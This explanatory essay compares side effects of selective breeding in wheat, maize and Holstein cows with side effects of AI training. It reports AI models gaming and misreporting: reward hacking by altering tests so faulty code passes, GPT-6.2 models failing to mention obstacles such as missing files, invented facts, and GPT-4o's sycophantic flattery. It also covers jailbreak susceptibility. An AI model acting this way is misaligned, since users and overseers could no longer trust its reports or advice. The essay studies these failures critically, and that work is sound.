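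Most of the added protein in the high-protein strain was zein, a group of storage proteins that lack lysine, an amino acid that people must get from food. Lysine made up an even smaller share of total protein in that strain than in ordinary maize, which is already short of it. The experimenters had selected for total protein, so adding zein raised a plant's chance of being selected as much as adding a more nutritious protein would have.

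The experiment is a poor guide to how much protein breeders could add without losing yield, because the experimenters selected on composition alone. But grain with more protein needs more nitrogen. Protein is about 16% nitrogen, so 5 tonnes of grain at 10.9% protein contain 87 kg of nitrogen. At 32% protein, the same harvest would contain 256 kg, more than researchers applied per hectare as fertiliser in the Chinese maize trial. On an ordinary field, a crop with that much protein would almost certainly produce less grain.

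### Fertility in Holstein cows

American Holsteins, the country's main dairy breed, provide a comparison from outside plant breeding. Between 1964 and 2004, their average annual milk yield rose by 79%, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days, although breeders were not trying to reduce fertility.

Since 1964, the University of Minnesota had kept one herd without selection and another that it selected for milk. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) report in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected herd. In the selected herd, milk yield rose and fertility fell, as they did nationally. Both herds had the same management and environment, so selection must have caused the difference. This is better evidence than most crop studies have, because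 the unselected herd was bred through the same decades, while those studies rely on stored seed.

VanRaden, a geneticist at the USDA, wrote in 2004 that farm records had included fertility for many years. The USDA had not routinely used those records to calculate breeding values because fertility has low heritability. Farmers could see that a cow was slow to conceive, but they had no official estimate of which bulls would produce fertile daughters.

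That changed in 2003, when the USDA introduced the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters expected to conceive in each 21-day cycle, and added it to the national selection index, which ranks animals by expected lifetime profit. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* says the decline in fertility had already slowed after 1994, when breeders began selecting for how long cows stay productive, and that it started to reverse in the early 2000s. Infertile cows tend to leave the herd early, so selecting for a longer productive life also favours fertility.

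From about 2008, breeders could estimate a young bull's merit from its DNA instead of waiting for its daughters to grow up. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* that the average age of the fathers of new bulls then fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. The genetic trend in fertility went from almost zero to clearly favourable. Milk, fat and protein yields also improved 50% to 100% faster than before.

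Fertility recovered while milk yield kept rising as fast as before. The trade-off may still have existed, because faster breeding allowed both traits to improve even if each held the other back. DNA tests speed up selection for whatever traits breeders value, so without a fertility score in the index, they might have sped up the decline in fertility.

The genetic results help explain why recovery was possible. Ma and colleagues estimated that selection had affected about 40% of the Holstein genome since 1964, but found no variant that selection had completely eliminated. They also found many fertility genes in the regions that had changed most. In those regions, variants that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower fertility.

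The size and timing of the recovery are less certain. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that actual pregnancy rates have risen more since 2000 than genetic merit has, partly because farmers adopted better breeding schedules. In 2026 the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding also revised how it calculates genetic merit. The old method assumed that farmers wait a fixed time after a cow calves before breeding her again, so a cow whose farmer chose to wait longer could be wrongly rated as having poor genes.

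The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) reports that a fertility trend that had appeared to be falling was rising once corrected. Breeders had therefore measured fertility and selected for it for years while their own figures wrongly showed it falling. The correction does not cast the same doubt on the earlier decline, because the two Minnesota herds were managed the same way.

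### The remaining trade-offs and the cost of measurement

Selection stopped or reversed the decline in every trait that breeders targeted, but how much yield this sacrifices depends on the trait. One likely reason is that some nutrients make up much more of the harvest than others. A tonne of the improved maize contains about 10 grams of provitamin A, and a tonne of zinc-bred wheat about 35 grams of zinc. Increasing either takes almost nothing away from starch. The same tonne of wheat contains 140 kg of protein, which needs nitrogen and energy that the plant could otherwise use to fill grain.

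The pooled wheat studies fit this explanation. Of the studies that compared different wheats, only 32% found significantly less zinc at higher yields, about half the share that found significantly less protein. The limits on zinc are more likely to be how much the roots absorb and how much the plant moves into the grain, which genes such as Gpc-B1 can increase. Moderate gains in zinc and provitamin A therefore seem compatible with rising yields, but large gains in protein probably are not. Whether the same is true of iron is unresolved, because breeders have not yet come close to the iron target.

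Measuring nutrients also adds work. Breeders can't see how much zinc a grain contains, and *Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars fall short* reports heritabilities for zinc and iron from 0.15 to 0.99, depending on the study. Where heritability is low, breeders have to test each line in several places. Once researchers have found a useful gene, breeders can avoid some of this testing by checking seedlings' DNA for it. A DNA test already exists for the wild emmer region.

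To keep laboratory costs down, the maize breeders chose orange kernels by eye in each generation and sent only the most promising lines to the laboratory, after five generations of inbreeding. They also measured the pigments in only 62 combinations of place and year, compared with 307 for yield. Staff had to pollinate the sampled plants by hand and cover the ears, because stray pollen from other maize would have changed the result.

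Most of the data on Holstein fertility already existed, and the main expense was analysing it. Fertility has a heritability of only 2.9%, which makes one cow's record almost useless for choosing parents, so the USDA required usable records from at least 10 daughters before it published a bull's fertility score. Fertility didn't need to dominate the index; USDA (2005) gave it 7% of the total weight, and by 2025 its share was 2.1%.

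## AI training experiments that measured properties outside the objective

AI researchers can run an experiment much like a side-by-side crop trial. They copy a model, train the copy to improve one capability, and test both versions on something the training did not reward. The original model stays unchanged, whereas crop researchers depend on whichever old seed survived. A consistent difference between the two versions must come from the training, although repeating the training can give a somewhat different result.

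Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often score the answers, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Questions that have no answer

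Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on mathematics makes a model less willing to say "I don't know". They used reinforcement learning to train four small open models (three from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Meta's Llama series) on about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then asked the models unanswerable questions, such as word problems with missing information or the question of where all the aliens live.

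Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of questions. But the models' average refusal rates were only between 0 and 20% at the start, so they had never reliably declined to answer such questions.

The scoring rule gives a likely reason for the fall. If a guess has probability p of being right, then:

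expected reward for guessing = p

expected reward for "I don't know" = 0

Guessing scores higher than refusing whenever the guess has any chance of being right, so the training selects against refusals even though nobody intended this. Refusals are therefore like the minerals in soft white wheat, which counted against a plant by raising its ash score. They are less like zinc in the Nebraska wheat programme, which had no direct effect on whether breeders kept a plant.

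*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention more broadly, using 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Both had learned by imitating worked examples, so training other than reinforcement learning can also cause this loss.

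Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and then training on people's preferences between answers mostly increased abstention. The final stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced it. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions.

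The later paper *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar loss. After reinforcement learning, a model declined 16.7% of questions about events after its training cutoff, down from 24.5%, but refused more harmless questions about ethics. Its refusals became less appropriate in both cases, which a general reluctance to refuse would not explain.

A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that calibration worsened after the stage of training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report and partly attributes the loss to benchmarks, most of which award zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer and so reward confident guessing. The paper also attributes it to developers generally not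 measuring calibration, but this is a weaker explanation because, as with zinc, lack of measurement would not by itself push calibration down.

### Lost abilities and unexpressed ones

A model that stops saying "I don't know" may still recognize that a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. Letting the models reason longer raised accuracy on mathematics, but abstention stayed flat or got worse. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without retraining.

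Evidence from models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that teaches a model to bluff. A probe, a simple test that reads information from a model's internal activity, still worked after the model's honest behaviour had collapsed.

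This resembles the wheat with silenced Gpc-B1 genes, which absorbed zinc and iron but left more of them in its leaves. If the ability survives, restoring the behaviour should take relatively little training. Song and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined: standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on a 2023 competition: standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
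|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Refusals rose far above their original level in three of the models. Accuracy fell most on the competition, while most changes on the other four mathematics tests were between 0 and 5 percentage points. The competition had only 40 problems, and the smallest model lost 10 points on it while hardly learning to refuse, so some of those losses may be noise. That model began to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

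Song and colleagues also found that the training carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after standard training. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. However, all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to almost every factual question would have scored 99% too, and the test needed answerable factual questions to rule this out.

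*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports this kind of overcorrection in models that search for information before answering. A model trained from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing refused 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic above suggests why, since guessing earns more reward on average than refusing only if it succeeds more than 5% of the time. A model at the start of training may rarely manage that, and once it refuses everything, it gets no practice at answering.

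Adding unanswerable questions also worked less well in that study than it had in mathematics. One model trained from scratch refused 52% of the time, while others that had already had some supervised training kept answering unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries a more gradual method, with supervised training on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions before reinforcement learning.

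### Following instructions

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mathematical training makes models worse at following instructions. They wrote 420 mathematics prompts with extra requirements, such as answering without commas or in fewer than 500 words, and used a program to check whether the models complied. They then trained four Qwen models in several ways. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model met every requirement.

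| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |

All twelve results are lower than before training, but most of the differences are too small to mean much individually. A fall from 10.0% to 7.9% is nine prompts out of 420, which chance could easily produce. Only Qwen2.5-7B had a large decline, from 67 prompts to between 32 and 44. The twelve results also depend on four starting scores, so one starting score that was high by chance could produce three apparent declines.

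These were raw models with little or no training in following instructions. They failed at least 84% of the prompts before the experiment began, so they had little ability to lose. The results are weaker evidence about assistants that start out following instructions well.

A small change to the reward seems to have prevented some of the loss. Fu and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward when a model used markers to separate its reasoning from its answer. With this bonus, Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement on 14.5% of prompts after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-1.5B rose slightly above its original score. The bonus did not help the two mathematics models, and it reduced the gain in mathematical accuracy for both general models.

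Longer reasoning may be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained another model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1% but mathematical accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%.

Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning raised the compliance of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the same prompts from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently follow more of the instructions than it usually did. It may usually have missed some because thousands of words of reasoning separated them from the answer.

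*ReasonIF* (2025) found that fewer than a quarter of models' chains of thought obeyed instructions about the reasoning itself. Without a comparison with the same models before reasoning training, it is unclear whether training reduced their ability to comply or they never had it.

### The range of problems a model can solve

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for each correct answer, so the reward doesn't directly measure how many different problems the model could solve given many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

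The two scores can move in opposite directions. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%, while the score on a single attempt barely changes.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others.

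| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but it could solve about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts. Most of the loss came late in training, after most of the gain. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 3.2 points and the 256-attempt score fell by 4.4, so stopping earlier would have kept most of the gain with little of the loss.

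In a separate comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, the 256-attempt scores ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three were slightly above the original model's 69.1%. On MATH-500, an easier test, full training raised the single-attempt score from 34.5% to 76.3% and lowered the 256-attempt score by less than one point.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score, since a wrong method sometimes gives the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved on one test. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in coding, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works.

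With enough attempts at 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. This result may depend on the method and amount of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training problems follow a suitable curriculum. Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

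The loss matters little when someone asks a question once, but more when a system generates hundreds of solutions and checks them automatically, because only one needs to be right.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to use a warmer style, whereas the earlier experiments trained a skill. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the facts, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

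The warm models made more mistakes on plain questions in all four tests of accuracy. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and was 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. The original models also made more mistakes when users stated wrong beliefs, but warmth training made them more likely to agree with those beliefs.

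As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the loss. The rewriting could still have introduced mistakes into the warm examples, since the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand. But such mistakes would not easily explain why sadness widened the gap.

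A general loss of ability is also unlikely. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the change.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, so training on one affects the other. They propose training models on examples that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist's disagreement with a client, but they did not test this.

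### Lessons that spread to other behaviour

Training can also change a property because the model applies a lesson more widely than anyone intended. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned reward hacking in coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Ibrahim and colleagues cite similar results from supervised training, in which examples of insecure code or bad advice led models to recommend illegal acts or express disturbing views.

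In these cases, the model seems to have learned something general from the examples, such as a disregard for what the user wants, and then acted on it elsewhere. Dilution is a poor explanation, because writing insecure code does not use up a resource that the model needs to give lawful advice. This kind of generalisation could also spread good behaviour, and may have done so when training on unanswerable mathematics problems led models to decline more unanswerable factual questions.

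Rewarding models for reward hacking does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) did this with models that had already been through character training, which teaches a model values and rules of conduct. Severe misbehaviour in unrelated situations stayed near zero. Lying increased in one of the models, but it also increased after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that were not designed to be hackable, so reward hacking may not have been the cause.

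In the same study, reinforcement learning also often weakened a preference for America that the models showed after character training. Scores on instruction following and science questions fell slightly in some experiments.

### Forgetting

Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, coding and instruction following.

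Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on the other tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new skill but lowered the other scores much more, especially after training on mathematics. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so a poor choice of settings for one method is unlikely to explain the difference.

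They found that forgetting depended on how far the training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The measure they used, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two sets of probabilities. One form of it is:

divergence = sum over all answers of [new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)]

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong one, C. The original model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Reinforcement learning can eliminate C and leave A twice as common as B, which gives a divergence from the original model of about 0.11. Supervised training on examples that always give B pushes the model towards always answering B, which gives a divergence of about 1.20. Both trained models always give an acceptable answer, but the second has diverged about eleven times as much.

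Shenfeld and colleagues predicted forgetting best with a version of the formula that weights each answer by its old probability. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. When they trained the small network on supervised examples chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which it tends to do because it starts from the model's own answers.

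Fu and colleagues' results partly agree. Supervised training halved Qwen2.5-7B's compliance, while reinforcement learning alone reduced it by about a third. But *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that the two methods caused similar amounts of forgetting when used to teach models to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that reinforcement learning increased toxic language less than supervised training did but increased stereotyping more, so reinforcement learning does not seem to protect every property equally.

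Shenfeld and colleagues' result is also compatible with the decline in "I don't know" answers in Song and colleagues' experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can still do something, and none was designed to test whether it declines unanswerable questions. The reward in Song and colleagues' experiment favoured guessing over refusing, which could change a model's habits without reducing its knowledge or skills.

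It remains unclear why a larger shift on one task damages others. Shenfeld and colleagues mention two possible causes, interference among the model's internal representations and limited capacity, but they did not test models as large as the leading commercial ones. Forecasts of side effects can also become wrong quickly. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an experiment in which forecasts made before training correctly ranked the effects of controlled changes to the reward for 30 steps, but the order had reversed by step 200. Predictions of correlated responses in mice similarly failed after several generations.

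### Which losses get published

Most of these experiments tested a property that researchers already suspected was declining. They are good evidence that particular losses happen, but poor evidence of how training affects a typical untracked property. Papers that find no change, for example that mathematical training left a model's politeness the same, would also attract less attention, so few people would write them.

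Selective publication could mislead readers even if every paper were correct. Suppose training changes 100 properties by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and researchers publish only the losses larger than 4 points. They would publish about 16 papers, with an average loss of about 6 points. Someone who read them all would wrongly conclude that training generally makes other properties worse. No study appears to have measured the size of this bias in research on AI side effects.

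Researchers who offer a solution also have a reason to choose a property that got worse, since one that improved would not need a solution. For example, *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes image generators produce more visual errors, and presents a method that reduces one kind of error by 49% and another by 38%. The problem may well be real despite this incentive.

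*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in some unrelated way, which a person reading the data would not expect. It found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight kinds of behaviour. Because the system was searching for them, the total does not show how often an ordinary dataset has such a side effect.

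Studies that measure many properties at once, like the German trial of 63 wheat traits, are less vulnerable to this bias. Among the AI studies, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* comes closest to that breadth. It found low to moderate forgetting after models learned to follow instructions, and moderate gains on questions they had previously got wrong, particularly in mathematics. Both effects tended to be smaller in larger models. These losses are much milder than the experiments on "I don't know" would suggest.

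Even broad studies can only measure properties that have tests. Benchmarks mostly cover skills that somebody already considered important, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* focused on properties related to trust, such as bias, toxicity and privacy. To estimate the average effect more fairly, researchers would need to list a wide range of properties before training, test a random selection and publish every result. Davis and colleagues did something similar when they chose 43 garden crops without looking at their nutrient values first.

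## Changes between released AI models

AI companies replace their models every few months and often publish test results for the old and new versions together. These comparisons show how the products people use have changed, but they are weak evidence about causes, because a company may change the training data, model size, training method and tests between releases. National food tables have a similar weakness. A controlled before-and-after experiment on a model avoids this problem by changing only the training.

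When a property gets worse between releases, the developer may have had no test for it, just as the Nebraska breeders had none for zinc. It may have had test results but made little use of them, as with the fertility records of American dairy cows before 2003. Or it may have known about the loss and released the model anyway, as Britain's cereal testers did when they accepted wheats susceptible to yellow rust.

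### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

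OpenAI trains these updates by supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it, and the company sets how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

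The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can do this together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, and each gets a quarter of the total weight when added.

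| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training still rewards candour over flattery when either new signal is added alone. Adding both reverses this, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher by the same margin as before. The real case was more complicated, since only one of the changes that OpenAI named was a new reward signal.

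Withdrawing the update removed every change at once, so the return to more balanced answers is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but it does not show which part did. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would take eight versions of the model. Neither account reports such an experiment or gives a figure for how much sycophancy rose.

### What OpenAI tested before the launch

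OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
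| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Not reported |

None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not part of the launch process. The company had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone and style.

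The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just added to training. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and that model will then score well in the trial. Similarly, a breeder who selected wheat by yield and then judged the new cultivar by yield would be unlikely to notice a loss of zinc.

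OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy being told it's a brave idea and press thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was good.

The company had to choose between good test results and the vaguer doubts of its expert testers. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". No launch test measured sycophancy, but the decision-makers had been warned. A sycophancy test would have quantified that warning, but the company also needed to let a tester's judgement count against a favourable user trial.

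OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It said it would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good or the evidence was only qualitative. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model early. It also said it would train models to be less sycophantic and give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

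OpenAI undid the damage much faster than a breeder could reverse a loss in a crop. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it had seen that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. A wheat breeder who still has the old seed needs at least a season to multiply it, and several years to breed a lost trait back into a new cultivar.

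### Invented facts in o1 and o3

OpenAI did measure how often its reasoning models made up facts, using PersonQA, an internal test made of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the testing report released with those models in April 2025, compares them with the earlier o1. The first two columns of figures below give the results, as reproduced by Willison (2025) in *21st April 2025*.

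| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither | Share of answers that were hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns are calculated by treating both published rates as shares of all the questions. For o1, the two rates add up to 63%. If accuracy covered only attempted answers, as OpenAI describes it, they should add up to about 100%.

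On this reading, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 partly because it answered more questions. For every 100 questions, it gave 29 more answers than o1, 12 right and 17 wrong. A larger share of its answers was also wrong, 36% compared with 25% for o1.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does none, o3 is ahead by 12 points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen only that improvement. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, o1 is ahead by 31 points to 26. They tie when a wrong answer does about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone checking a stranger's biography before an interview would probably consider a wrong answer more harmful than that.

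One would expect this pattern from training that favours guessing over "I don't know". But o3 and o1 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that such training caused it, and a controlled experiment on smaller models is better evidence for the mechanism. Willison found the rise on PersonQA interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He could find no further details of the test, and outsiders can't check the result without the questions.

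OpenAI measured hallucination and published the result, but the measurement seems to have had little influence on releases. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had used tests of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress" than to block a launch directly. The dairy industry long treated its fertility records similarly.

OpenAI appears to have stopped reporting PersonQA for its main models, so it is hard to say whether the rate has improved since the 33% recorded for o3. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes only one hallucination test, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, has the same single heading. The missing PersonQA rates leave the same kind of gap that the American food tables had for zinc.

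A test on flagged cases covers mistakes that mattered to real users, but it can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each make random mistakes on 10% of questions, and a developer collects only the questions that the older one got wrong. The newer model will fail about 10% of them, which looks like a huge improvement on a model that failed them all. Running the older model again on the same questions removes most of this bias, because most of its random mistakes would not recur.

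User reports can't reliably show whether a new model makes more mistakes. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, says that developers noticed more hallucinations in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November. But people who encounter a mistake are more likely to post about it than people who don't, and the developers were not all asking the same questions.

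### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It compared them with GPT-6 Astra, its leading model since September, and found similar results on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

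Suppose someone asks a model to total a year's sales from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. A model that invents figures for March has acted improperly. A model that adds up the other eleven months and presents the sum as the annual total has failed to report an obstacle. Reducing the first kind of failure may not reduce the second, so a single score for "good behaviour" could rise while reports became less trustworthy.

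The size of the change is less clear than its direction. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline from the technology news site The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline leaves out what Astra is being compared with. Doubling also means little without a starting rate. A rise from 1% to 2% would affect one more task in every hundred, while a rise from 20% to 40% would affect twenty more.

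OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore mention obstacles more often than they do by default, just as reasoning models abstained more often when a prompt described when to abstain. People who use the models through other software may not benefit from those instructions.

OpenAI measured this decline, published it and released the models, so the trait was not unmeasured. The closest crop case is yellow rust, although the cereal testers gave higher yield as their reason, while OpenAI may have judged that the instructions in Codex were enough. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. It did not set a level at which a launch must stop, so it could formally consider a problem and still go ahead.

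OpenAI handled another decline differently. Its new models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules with a cleverly worded request. Testing gave the company a chance to act before release, and it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but says the change only partly solved the problem.

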